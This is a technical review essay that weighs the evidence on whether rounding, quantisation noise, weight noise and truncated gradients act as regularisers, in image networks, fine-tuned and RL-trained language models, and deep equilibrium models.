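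*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) compared rounding with random noise. One test added Gaussian noise to the weights and activations (the units' outputs) until accuracy fell halfway to chance, and another reduced the number of bits until accuracy fell by the same amount. In simple fully connected networks, the rounding error at that point was about as large as the noise. In most of the image networks trained on CIFAR-10, it could be as small as 0.64 times the noise, so rounding did up to about 1.5 times as much harm as noise of equal size.

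The expansion behind the formula can fail even for tiny errors. Two of the nine released language models that Tarawneh measured responded nonlinearly to noise of only 0.2%. One was Pythia-160m, whose 4-bit version collapsed in Armstrong's experiment.

### Rounding after training and during it

The simplest way to store weights in few bits is to train the network at full precision and then round them. This cannot regularise the network, because the rounding does not affect training.

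Quantisation-aware training instead puts the rounding inside the training loop. The computer keeps a precise copy w of each weight, but calculates the network's output and loss with the rounded value q. A small change in w usually leaves q unchanged, so the exact gradient with respect to w is almost always zero and gives training nothing to follow. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient:

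w → w − η ∂L/∂q

Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.26, the spacing is 0.1, the loss is ½(q − 0.26)² and the learning rate η is 0.1. While the rounded weight q is 0.2, each step raises the precise copy w by 0.006. When w passes 0.25, q jumps to 0.3, and each step then lowers w by 0.004. w then hovers around 0.25, with q at 0.3 for 60% of the steps and at 0.2 for the other 40%. The average of q is 0.26, the same as with random rounding, even though this process is deterministic.

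The average squared error of q is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024. Training precisely and then rounding 0.26 to 0.3 would give a smaller squared error, 0.0016. In a real network, training with rounding usually works better than rounding afterwards, partly because training can then adjust some weights to make up for rounding errors in others.

The figure of 0.0024 is again p(1 − p)d². *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) derives the same term for linear regression with many inputs and a very small learning rate. If the grid covers the value that training is approaching, the extra expected error from rounding the weights is this term multiplied by a factor for the size of the inputs. The term is never negative, so rounding the weights cannot improve generalisation in this limit.

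They did find that rounding the inputs can keep training stable at higher learning rates, which they describe as implicit regularisation. Without a weight penalty, the highest stable rate is 2 divided by the mean square of the rounded inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, rounding to −1, 0 or 1 reduces the mean square from 1 to 0.62, which raises the limit from 2 to about 3.2. Scaling down the inputs would raise the limit in the same way. In their simulations of training with rounded weights, also rounding the inputs clearly increased the error on new data.

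### Higher test accuracy with 8-bit training

The idea that rounding regularises dates back to at least 2015, when Courbariaux, Bengio and David trained networks with only two possible values per weight and attributed their good results on small image datasets to the noise in the weights. In 2016, Merolla and colleagues showed that clipping weights during training acts like a penalty on weights outside a fixed range. In 2022, Zhang, Yin and Wang studied two-layer networks with randomly rounded two-valued weights, and found lower training accuracy but a smaller generalisation gap. They attributed this to lower capacity, meaning that such networks can represent fewer functions.

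In *QReg*, AskariHemmat, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2022) review this work and note that regularisation was only a conjectured explanation in most reports of higher accuracy after quantisation. To test this explanation, they trained several image classifiers and an object detector, YOLOv5n, with 2, 4 and 8 bits and at full precision. They evaluated each network on the ordinary test images and on 19 versions distorted by changes such as blur, fog or added noise. The table gives the difference from the full-precision network in percentage points.

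| Network and data | Test images | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | +0.7 | −0.2 | −9.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Distorted (average) | +1.3 | +1.1 | −3.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | +3.6 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Distorted (average) | +2.7 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| YOLOv5n, VOC | Ordinary | +3.3 | −4.2 | −17.8 |
| YOLOv5n, VOC | Distorted (average) | +1.6 | −3.9 | −14.1 |

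The 8-bit networks did better in all three cases. The 3.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to result from the choice of test images. It would also be surprisingly large for an effect of the random seed, though AskariHemmat and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used.

It is less clear that the gain came from regularisation. The paper does not report training accuracies, so readers cannot check whether the 8-bit networks fitted the training data less closely. Its most direct evidence is a plot of YOLOv5n's loss on validation images, which shows heavy overfitting at full precision and much less with 4 or 8 bits. But the 4-bit detector scored 4.2 points below the full-precision one on ordinary test images, so less overfitting did not guarantee a better result.

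The sizes of the gains are also hard to explain by noise alone, because they were similar at 8 and 4 bits even though the amounts of noise differ greatly. ResNet-18 gained 3.6 points with 8 bits and 2.7 points with 4. With LSQ, one of the rounding methods in the study, the variance of the rounding error at the start of training is about 18 times as large at 4 bits as at 8. On a grid that just spans the weights, it is about 330 times as large.

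Clipping large values may therefore matter more than rounding. Quantisation methods do both, and one method in the study, PACT, learns an upper limit for the activations. The ordinary full-precision network has no such limit. Training a network with clipping but no rounding would show how much each contributes.

The full-precision networks may also have had too little regularisation. AskariHemmat and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 for all networks. They added it after both the full-precision and the rounded networks had performed poorly without it, so rounding alone was evidently not enough. The full-precision detector overfitted so badly that stronger weight decay or earlier stopping might have helped it as much as 8-bit rounding did.

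### Training with the noise but not the rounding

A newer method trains networks with almost exactly the random noise that the simple model assumes. *Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* (Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues, 2026) gives every weight two trainable endpoints. At each training step, every weight takes a separate, uniformly random value between its endpoints. A penalty pushes the endpoints at least one grid spacing d apart, and where it succeeds, the noise has a variance of at least d²/12. The method rounds only once, at the end, by moving the midpoint of each pair to the nearest level.

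In many cases the midpoint was more accurate than an ordinarily trained network even before rounding. This suggests that random noise about as large as rounding errors can regularise a network without any rounding. However, the method also averages two sets of weights, and earlier studies found that averaging weights from different points in training often improves generalisation by itself.

In 2024, Javed, Le and Salzmann developed QT-DoG, a related method that uses quantisation to prepare networks for unfamiliar kinds of data, such as drawings when all the training images were photographs. Ichikawa and colleagues cite it among studies that describe quantisation as an implicit regulariser that steers training towards flatter minima. This explanation holds only if rounding flattens the minimum and flatness helps on unfamiliar data. The second assumption is doubtful, since the sharper CLIP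 models in Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison tended to do better on unusual images.

### A fine-tuning gain of two examples

Yasuno (2026), in *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents*, claims that 4-bit weights have a regularising effect in fine-tuning. The task was to read a Japanese description of damage to a bridge and choose among ten causes, such as salt or frost. Yasuno compared LoRA, which trains a small correction to a language model's frozen weights, with QLoRA, a version that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits.

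With 4-bit weights, validation accuracy rose by 2.57 points on a dataset with fairly balanced classes and fell by 1.16 points on an imbalanced one. Yasuno concludes that quantisation noise regularises when the classes are balanced, and recommends 4-bit weights if the largest class has fewer than ten times as many examples as the smallest.

The validation sets were far too small to support this rule. Each contained a fifth of its dataset, and the percentages correspond to the following counts:

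| Dataset | Validation examples | Correct with LoRA | Correct with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 78 | 65 | 67 |
| Imbalanced | 86 | 79 | 78 |

The gain is therefore two examples and the loss is one. Even if the two models disagreed on only two balanced examples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 examples (√2). For each model, Yasuno also used whichever of the 20 epochs had the best validation accuracy, and reports no repeated runs with different seeds. On a separate test set of 116 examples, both methods got 101 right.

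QLoRA had a larger lead over LoRA on 100 additional descriptions written to differ from the training data, getting 47 right to LoRA's 34. If the two models' results differed on 33 of these, the lead would be 2.3 standard errors. But there were ten descriptions for each cause, and a model could get all ten right or all ten wrong, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent examples would. A third method, QA-LoRA, also used 4-bit frozen weights but got 30 right, fewer than LoRA. Yasuno attributes this to an overly strong penalty on QA-LoRA's trained correction.

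LoRA and QLoRA both freeze the original weights, so storing them in 4 bits does not reduce what training can change. This also conflicts with Yasuno's argument that having only 16 possible values per weight prevents the network from memorising its training data. The rounding errors are fixed before fine-tuning begins, so the trained correction can adapt to them.

### Rounded data as a form of ridge regression

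Linear regression again allows a more exact analysis. In *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhang, Su and Zou (2026) studied SGD that uses each example once and rounds the data, weights, activations and gradients. For random rounding with an average error of zero, they proved upper bounds on the expected error on new data.

Rounding the weights, activations or gradients adds to the noise in training. When the rounding levels are evenly spaced, larger batches average out the noise from rounding activations and gradients, but not the noise from rounding weights.

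Rounding the data, by contrast, adds ε to the curvature of the loss in every direction, where ε is the variance of the rounding errors. Along a direction of curvature c, the best weight for the rounded data is then c/(c + ε) times the true one. Ridge regression shrinks weights by the same factor, and the two match because random rounding of the inputs is a kind of input noise. Zhang, Su and Zou treat the effect as a distortion of the data's spectrum, the list of curvatures in all directions.

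The distortion is greatest in flat directions. In the simulations, the curvatures were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, down to 1/40,000 with 200 inputs. An ε of 0.01 changes the first by 1%, but makes the last about 400 times as large. Coarser rounding on an even grid increased the error on new data, and the increase was larger with more inputs.

Floating-point formats do less damage because they space their levels more finely near zero. Their errors are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded, so rounding the data multiplies all the curvatures by about the same factor. In the simulations, results with this kind of rounding stayed close to those at full precision.

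Rounding may still help in some cases, because these results only give upper bounds on the error, and the actual error may be much lower. Like ridge regression, random rounding of the data should help when there are too few examples to determine the weights well. A well-chosen ridge penalty would provide the same benefit without the extra noise.

### Why trained networks tolerate rounding

Of these experiments, only those on 8-bit training and on random points between endpoints give good evidence of a gain over the exact network. The first did not separate the effects of rounding and clipping, and the second did not round during training. Most recent research is instead about how networks tolerate rounding of their weights with so little loss of accuracy.

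Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most of the weights of the language model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits without further training. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points. Accuracy rose on two of them, by 0.17 and 0.37 points, but the uncertainty in those scores was about 1.4 and 1.7 points, so these gains are not evidence of a benefit. The loss on ordinary text rose slightly, and the model's most likely next token changed at about one position in ten.

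When the weights of a trained model and a randomly initialised one were rounded in the same way, they stayed equally close to their original values. But the resulting error in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model predicts the next token, was 5.5 times as large in the random model. Training must therefore have made the model more tolerant of rounding, even though it never involved rounding. The usual explanation for this tolerance, that rounded weights stay close to the originals, doesn't account for the difference.

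Chen and colleagues traced much of this tolerance to errors that partly cancel. Each block of layers passes on the error from earlier blocks and adds its own. If E is the inherited error and N the new one, the squared length of their sum is

‖E + N‖² = ‖E‖² + ‖N‖² + 2 E·N

In the random model, E and N were almost unrelated, so the last term was close to zero. In the trained model, N tended to point against E, which cancelled about half of what the ‖N‖² terms contributed over the first 48 of the 64 blocks. When the researchers removed this cancellation from the middle blocks, the final error relative to the size of the hidden state almost tripled.

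The last layer reduces the effect further. Rounding turned the final hidden state by about 12.5 degrees on average. The score of each possible next token depends on the angle between this state and that token's weight vector, and rounding changed these angles by only about 0.16 degrees.

Tarawneh looked for the same cancellation in much smaller networks and did not find it, so it may depend on the type of model or its training. Tarawneh mainly studied how noise tolerance changes with depth. Training with noise roughly doubled the noise that shallow networks could tolerate, but the advantage shrank in deeper networks and disappeared in plain fully connected ones with 24 layers. Tarawneh calls this a paradox of quantisation-aware training, although most of the experiments used Gaussian noise rather than rounding.

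Making these plain networks four times as deep divided the noise they could tolerate by about 2.6 after ordinary training and by about 4.1 after noisy training. Each figure comes from ten seeds. Some of the decline may be due to insufficient training, since doubling the training time of a 64-layer image network restored part of the advantage.

The small-noise formula does not explain the decline. Training with noise reduced the plain networks' sensitivity to small disturbances by a similar factor at every depth, which should have given deep and shallow networks the same advantage. The difference arose at larger disturbances, where the formula no longer holds. Tarawneh measured how much noise the networks could withstand, not whether noisy training made them more accurate without noise.

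OPTQ, a widely used rounding method, itself needs a regulariser. It rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error on a sample of inputs, called the calibration data. Suppose two weights are both 0.26, the rounding levels are 0.1 apart, and their inputs are always equal in the calibration data. OPTQ rounds the first weight up to 0.3, lowers the second to 0.22 to compensate, and then rounds it to 0.2. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.50 instead of 0.52, whereas rounding both weights to the nearest level would give 0.60.

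If the inputs were equal only by coincidence, OPTQ has overfitted its calibration data and the compensation increases the error. For unrelated inputs with a mean square of 1, OPTQ's expected squared error is 0.04² + 0.06² = 0.0052, compared with 0.0032 for ordinary rounding. To limit this overfitting, OPTQ uses a ridge penalty λ, which makes the adjustments smaller.

George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization*, derived a new rule for choosing λ. With m calibration examples and N weights per unit, they recommend

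λ = S / (m^(1/3) · min(m, N)^(2/3))

where S is the sum of all the squared inputs in the calibration data. A common earlier choice was 0.01 S/N. With 16 examples and 64 weights, the new value is 400 times as large. In simulations with 64 weights and 30 trials per setting, the older rules could produce large errors when calibration examples were few. The new rule avoided most of this problem and still gave small errors when there were many examples and the inputs were strongly related. George and Saab measure error as the distance from the full-precision output, so a perfect score would mean only that rounding had changed nothing.

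## Four-bit language models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training data. It writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *QeRL* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reported that 4-bit weights can improve this training because the rounding errors lead the model to try a wider range of answers.

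They used LoRA and stored only the frozen weights in 4 bits, not the two small matrices that make up the trained correction. In some of the experiments the learning rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If the reward rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

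Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each gets an advantage of 1.73, and the six wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 85% of the time if each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, and 66% of the time if the chance is 5%.

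### How rounding could widen the search

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when they are equal. Entropy often falls quickly during reinforcement learning. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, explain that rewarding a token the model already favours makes it even more likely, and that the model samples such tokens most often. The model's answers to each problem then become more alike, so it learns less from comparing them.

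Huang and colleagues measured higher entropy in 4-bit models than in 16-bit ones, particularly early in training. They attribute this to rounding errors that pass through the layers and disturb the scores behind the token probabilities, which flattens the distribution. A single error can also sharpen it. If the odds between two tokens are 9 to 1, raising the logarithm of the odds by 1 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.17, while reducing it by 1 raises the entropy to 0.54. The average of the two results is 0.35, so when the model is confident, errors in both directions raise the entropy slightly on average.

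Rounding errors stay the same throughout training, whereas a search needs variety at first and less of it later. Huang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise, which they describe as drawn afresh for each forward pass (one run of the network). They divide training into ten stages, with no added noise in the first. From then on, the standard deviation in stage k is

σ(k) = 0.01 × 0.05^((k−1)/9)

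so it starts at 0.01 and shrinks by about 28% from one stage to the next. To save memory, they add the noise to the scaling factors of the normalisation layers. If a scaling factor is 1, noise of 0.01 has the same effect as enlarging every weight that reads that channel by 1%.

This mechanism is exploration, which changes the data the model trains on, whereas a penalty on complexity leads to a different, usually worse, fit to the existing data. With exploration, a correct answer that the model would otherwise hardly ever write can appear and earn a reward, so the training reward should increase. On a harder set of maths problems, the reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose rapidly within 200 steps with QeRL, but only after more than 500 steps with 16-bit LoRA.

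In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers it is given, so it does not need to search for them. Huang and colleagues argue that noise often harms this kind of training because it makes the imitation less accurate. There are exceptions, such as the modest gains from weight noise in Flat-LoRA.

### One format out of three

The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats that differ in their rounding levels and in how they scale groups of weights. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

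| Weights and training | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 61.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| 16-bit LoRA | 61.2 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| NF4 LoRA | 57.5 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
| MXFP4 LoRA | 59.8 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 LoRA | 59.4 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 LoRA with added noise | 59.4 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 90.8 |

Huang and colleagues write that 4-bit models "consistently outperform their 16-bit counterparts". In this table, only NVFP4 beats 16-bit LoRA. The other two formats tie with 16-bit LoRA once and lose to it three times. NVFP4's lead on the 7B model is only 0.4 points without the added noise, or about five of the 1,319 test problems. Its 7.2-point lead on the 3B model is much too large to come from the choice of test problems, though the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

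Larger rounding errors did not bring larger gains. On the 7B model, NF4 lost the most accuracy from rounding and ended with the lowest score, while NVFP4 lost the least and ended with the highest. NF4 and MXFP4 may be too noisy, but the ranking would be the same if rounding only did harm and NVFP4 beat 16-bit LoRA for another reason.

The best 7B result beat 16-bit LoRA by 2.7 points, and the added noise supplied 2.3 of them. On the 3B model, the margin was 7.6 points, of which the noise supplied only 0.4. This noise does not come from rounding and could also be added to a 16-bit model.

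On four harder benchmarks, 4-bit models with added noise beat 16-bit LoRA by an average of 0.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.8 at 14 billion and 3.4 at 32 billion. Without the noise, the 4-bit models led by 1.3 and 0.3 points at the two smaller sizes and trailed by 0.8 at the largest. The 3.4-point gain comes from two small competition tests, where the 4-bit model with noise got about two more answers right out of 30 and three more out of 40. On the largest benchmark, which has 500 problems, 16-bit LoRA scored slightly higher, 83.6% to 83.3%.

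### A baseline with half the learning rate

Huang and colleagues trained the 4-bit models at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the 16-bit LoRA models at 0.000005. They chose the lower rate because 16-bit training collapsed in its later stages at higher rates. When they used 0.000005 for both on the 7B model, QeRL was only marginally ahead in training reward. Much of its advantage may therefore come from tolerating larger steps, which helps optimisation. The doubled learning rate could also explain part of the faster rise in reward.

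Showing that exploration caused the gain would require testing a 16-bit model with the same added noise, or one that samples at a higher temperature. Sampling divides all token scores by the temperature, so a higher temperature makes the distribution flatter. At a temperature of 1.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.19, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.48. All the models in QeRL sampled at a temperature of 1 during training. If the gain comes from a flatter distribution, a higher temperature should help too, without any rounding. Another simple option is to start each answer at a high temperature and lower it as the answer continues. This consistently beat a fixed temperature in *Let it Calm* (2025).

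### When sampling and training disagree

The collapse of 16-bit training may itself be a rounding problem. To save time, developers usually generate answers with one program and calculate gradients with another. Both use the same weights, but they round intermediate results differently. The answers therefore come from a distribution μ, while the gradient formula is meant for answers from a slightly different one, π. Multiplying each answer's contribution by the ratio π(y)/μ(y) corrects for this, but the ratio can become extreme for long answers. If π gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher than μ did, the ratio for an answer of 2,000 tokens would be 7.4.

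In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch between training and inference to BF16, the commonly used 16-bit format that QeRL's baseline also uses. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

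They tested both formats on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should reach almost 100%. With BF16, a standard version of GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training accuracy came close to 100%. Training in BF16 but sampling with 32-bit numbers also prevented the collapse, although sampling took almost three times as long. In these experiments, more exact arithmetic was clearly better, and there was no sign that the extra rounding noise of BF16 led to useful exploration.

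Qi and colleagues saw the same problem with LoRA. Training in BF16 collapsed after roughly 600 steps, while training in FP16 remained stable. They used four times the learning rate of QeRL's 4-bit models, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But an FP16 baseline might have worked at the higher learning rate where QeRL's BF16 baseline failed. The difference between BF16 and FP16 does not explain why the 4-bit models worked at that rate, since they also use BF16 for everything except the frozen weights.

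The mismatch is worse when only the sampling model has few bits. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way, and it scored an average of 45.7 in maths, compared with 52.1 when both sampling and training used BF16. Errors built up over long answers until the model produced repetitive, garbled text. Their own method, which also uses low-bit arithmetic when the training program calculates probabilities, scored 51.2. *AIS* (2026) identifies the same divergence as the root cause of the mismatch with 8-bit sampling.

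QeRL avoids most of this problem by using the same 4-bit weights for sampling and training, and it also keeps the activations in 16 bits. In *QUADS* (2026), rewards collapsed when the sampling model used NVFP4 for both weights and activations while training used BF16. Further tests suggested that the activations were the cause.

### Tests by other researchers

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained four Qwen3 models on maths problems. The table shows the models' average reward on test problems, where a correct answer in the right format earns 1.1.

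| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| Full precision, all weights | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| 4-bit weights with LoRA | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| 8-bit rounding during training | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |

Neither kind of rounding beat full precision at any size. This is only a partial test of QeRL, because the study trained all the weights of its full-precision models and had no 16-bit LoRA baseline. The 4-bit format was NF4, which did not beat 16-bit LoRA in QeRL either.

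The 8-bit results are harder to reconcile with a general benefit from rounding. Rounding errors are smaller with 8 bits, yet three of the four models did worse than with 4-bit LoRA, and the 4B model ended slightly below its untrained score. A possible reason, described in *QuRL* (Li et al., 2026), is that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little at each step that rounding can hide the change. LoRA avoids this because its trained matrices are not rounded.

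The 2026 conference version of *QeRL* limits the claim about exploration to reinforcement learning with LoRA. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used NVFP4 for training itself and reached a reward of about 0.95, matching BF16.

### Weight noise without rounding

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the missing control by adding random noise to the weights of ordinary models. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the noise fixed while the model wrote each answer, so that it would follow one consistent line of reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, at least one of 256 answers was correct 74.7% of the time with ordinary training and 77.1% of the time with noise of constant strength. The noise also beat training at the best of several temperatures on all four benchmarks, although the lead was at most 2.2 points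 on three of them.

These gains differ from those QeRL reports, which are mainly in the accuracy of single answers. In a 4-billion-parameter model, Bai and colleagues found that noise raised success with 256 attempts from 72.0% to 72.5% but lowered single-answer accuracy from 33.8% to 31.9%. Noise also creates a new mismatch, because the perturbed model generates the answers but training updates the clean one. Correcting for this with a capped version of the ratio π/μ raised success with 256 attempts from 74.3% to 76.9%.

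Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, measured single-answer accuracy. They used an optimiser that learns how much noise to add to each weight, and allowed every method 16 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Method | Olmo-3 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
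|---|---|---|
| GRPO without noise | 42.99 | 45.37 |
| Higher temperature when entropy falls | 41.47 | 45.78 |
| One noisy model per step | 42.73 | 46.19 |
| Four noisy models, answers compared separately | 43.22 | 46.39 |
| Four noisy models, answers compared together | 44.04 | 46.88 |

The last method's lead over GRPO held across three random seeds. Using one noisy model per step, the approach closest to QeRL's added noise, helped only one of the two models. The learned noise levels also mattered, since the best method fell below GRPO when Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced them with the same fixed level for every weight, matched in overall size. QeRL's added noise also has a single level for all channels at any given stage.

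They also questioned entropy as a measure of exploration. Instead, they compared the number of problems that a method solved at least once and GRPO never solved with the number for which the reverse was true. Throughout training, the methods with four noisy models gained more problems than they lost, while raising the temperature lost more than it gained. Directly rewarding high entropy produced more variety, but mostly in wrong answers. Entropy fell steeply during training in the most accurate method, so the higher entropy of QeRL's 4-bit models is weak evidence that they explored better.

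## Truncated gradients in networks that iterate to a solution

Some networks apply the same layer over and over until its output stops changing. Calculating their exact gradient takes a lot of computation, so researchers often stop the calculation early. This truncation always drops the same part of the gradient for the same weights and data, so the resulting error does not average to zero as the noise from small random batches does. Truncation has still improved test accuracy in some experiments, though it has badly reduced it in others.

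### The exact gradient as a series

In a deep equilibrium model, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, a layer F takes a state h, the input x and the weights θ, and returns a new state. The prediction comes from the equilibrium h*, the state that the layer leaves unchanged:

h* = F(h*, x, θ)

One can find h* by applying the layer repeatedly or by using a faster equation solver. Either way, the model behaves like a network with infinitely many identical layers.

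Changing a weight affects h* in two ways. It changes what the layer does to a given state, and it also changes the state that the layer receives. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dh*/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + J dh*/dθ

where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to the incoming state. Solving for dh*/dθ gives

dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix. J can have more than a million rows and columns, far too many to invert directly, so the usual method runs a second iterative solver for each gradient. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, put the cost at over 30 solver steps, and at weeks of training on eight GPUs for even a small ImageNet model.

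The inverse is also the sum of a series. Multiplying I + J + J² + … + J^(k−1) by I − J cancels everything except I − J^k. If J^k shrinks to zero as k grows, then

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The term I covers a weight's effect on the last application of the layer, J covers its effect through the application before that, and so on. Keeping only I gives the one-step gradient, which treats the state entering the last application as fixed.

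Geng and colleagues instead keep a few terms of a damped series. They replace the layer's output by a mixture of the new state and the old one, λF + (1 − λ)h. This has the same equilibrium, but its Jacobian is B = λJ + (1 − λ)I, and the series becomes

(I − J)⁻¹ = λ(I + B + B² + B³ + …)

They call the gradient from the first k terms a phantom gradient, and they mostly used k = 5 with λ between 0.5 and 0.8. The model still finds its equilibrium and makes predictions in the same way.

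### The size and direction of the error

Suppose the state is a single number, so that J is a number a. The exact gradient multiplies ∂F/∂θ by 1/(1 − a), and the truncated series keeps this share of it:

1 − (1 − λ(1 − a))^k

| a | Exact multiplier | One term | Two terms | Five terms | Five damped terms (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 97% | 76% |
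| −0.9 | 0.53 | 190% | 19% | 159% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 250% | −125% | 859% | 100% |

When a is between 0 and 1, the truncated gradient is too small but has the right sign, so a higher learning rate could compensate. In the last row, the output would never settle if the layer were applied repeatedly, although an equation solver can still find the equilibrium. The undamped series doesn't converge in that case either, and with two terms the gradient has the wrong sign.

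In a model with many state values, truncation also changes the gradient's direction. For example, if two directions in state space have a = 0.9 and a = 0, and ∂F/∂θ is the same in each, the exact gradient is (10, 1) and the one-step gradient is (1, 1). These are about 39 degrees apart. A gradient with five damped terms is about 18 degrees from the exact one.

The formula for the share is the same as for early stopping in least squares, with λ as the learning rate and 1 − a as the curvature. But truncation shrinks parts of each gradient rather than the solution, as early stopping does. With squared error, both the exact and the truncated gradient are zero once a model fits every training example exactly. Truncation can therefore influence which perfect fit training reaches, but it cannot move the weights away from a perfect fit.

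Geng and colleagues proved that the phantom gradient points within 90 degrees of the exact one if the size of B^k is below 1/κ², where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of ∂F/∂θ. This condition is demanding, since meeting it would take 28 damped terms for κ = 2 and a direction with a = 0.9. In practice, five-term gradients usually worked, and on CIFAR-10 the measured angle stayed below 90 degrees during training. The theory is about lowering the training loss and doesn't cover test error.

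### Gains on images, none on text or graphs

The table compares the phantom gradient with the usual solver-based gradient. For the graph tasks, it gives the range over three values of λ.

| Task | Measure | Solver-based gradient | Phantom gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| Wikitext-103 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
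| Wikitext-103, with a penalty on J | Perplexity | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| COX2 (graphs) | Accuracy | 84.1% | 83.0–83.9% |
| PROTEINS (graphs) | Accuracy | 78.6% | 78.4–78.8% |
| PPI (graphs) | F1 score | 97.6% | 96.2–98.2% |

The gain of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 is about seven times the standard deviation between runs, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The ImageNet gain is much smaller and has no measure of spread. On COX2 and PROTEINS, the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. On PPI, the score fell from 98.2% to 96.2% as λ rose from 0.5 to 1, so the choice of damping mattered more than the choice of gradient.

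On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the phantom gradient was clearly worse until Geng and colleagues added an explicit penalty on the size of J. The models with the penalty also placed their normalisation layers differently, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Running the equilibrium solver for more steps lowered the perplexity to 24.0, matching the original model.

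### Noise, pretraining or stability

Geng and colleagues mention earlier findings that moderate gradient noise improves generalisation. Nguyen and Mauch (2022) suggest the same in *Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models*, citing An's 1996 experiments, among others. But An found that noise on the weight updates had practically no effect, and the truncation error isn't random.

There is weak evidence that truncating the gradient has a regularising effect. In a small CIFAR-10 model, dropout added 1.3 points with the solver-based gradient but only 0.3 with the phantom gradient, as one would expect if truncation already provided some of the same regularisation. However, the phantom-gradient comparison also went from five steps to nine, and results varied by about 0.5 points between runs.

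A more mundane explanation involves pretraining. Early in training, the solver often fails to find an equilibrium, which makes the supposedly exact gradient wrong. Developers therefore first train the layer as an ordinary network with a fixed number of repetitions. When Geng and colleagues skipped this stage, the small model's accuracy with the solver-based gradient fell from 85.0% to 82.3%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 to 1.3 points.

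Their preferred version of the phantom gradient does not need the extra stage. It starts from wherever the solver stopped, takes k more damped steps and backpropagates through those. The result is the true gradient of a short ordinary network, so it still makes sense when the solver has failed. Nguyen and Mauch compared several gradients with and without pretraining, using the version of the phantom gradient that evaluates the series directly. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

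| Gradient | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative solver | 91.64% | 92.29% |
| One-step | 91.56% | 91.99% |
| Phantom | 93.42% | 92.46% |
| Inverse reused from the search for the equilibrium | 92.01% | 93.08% |

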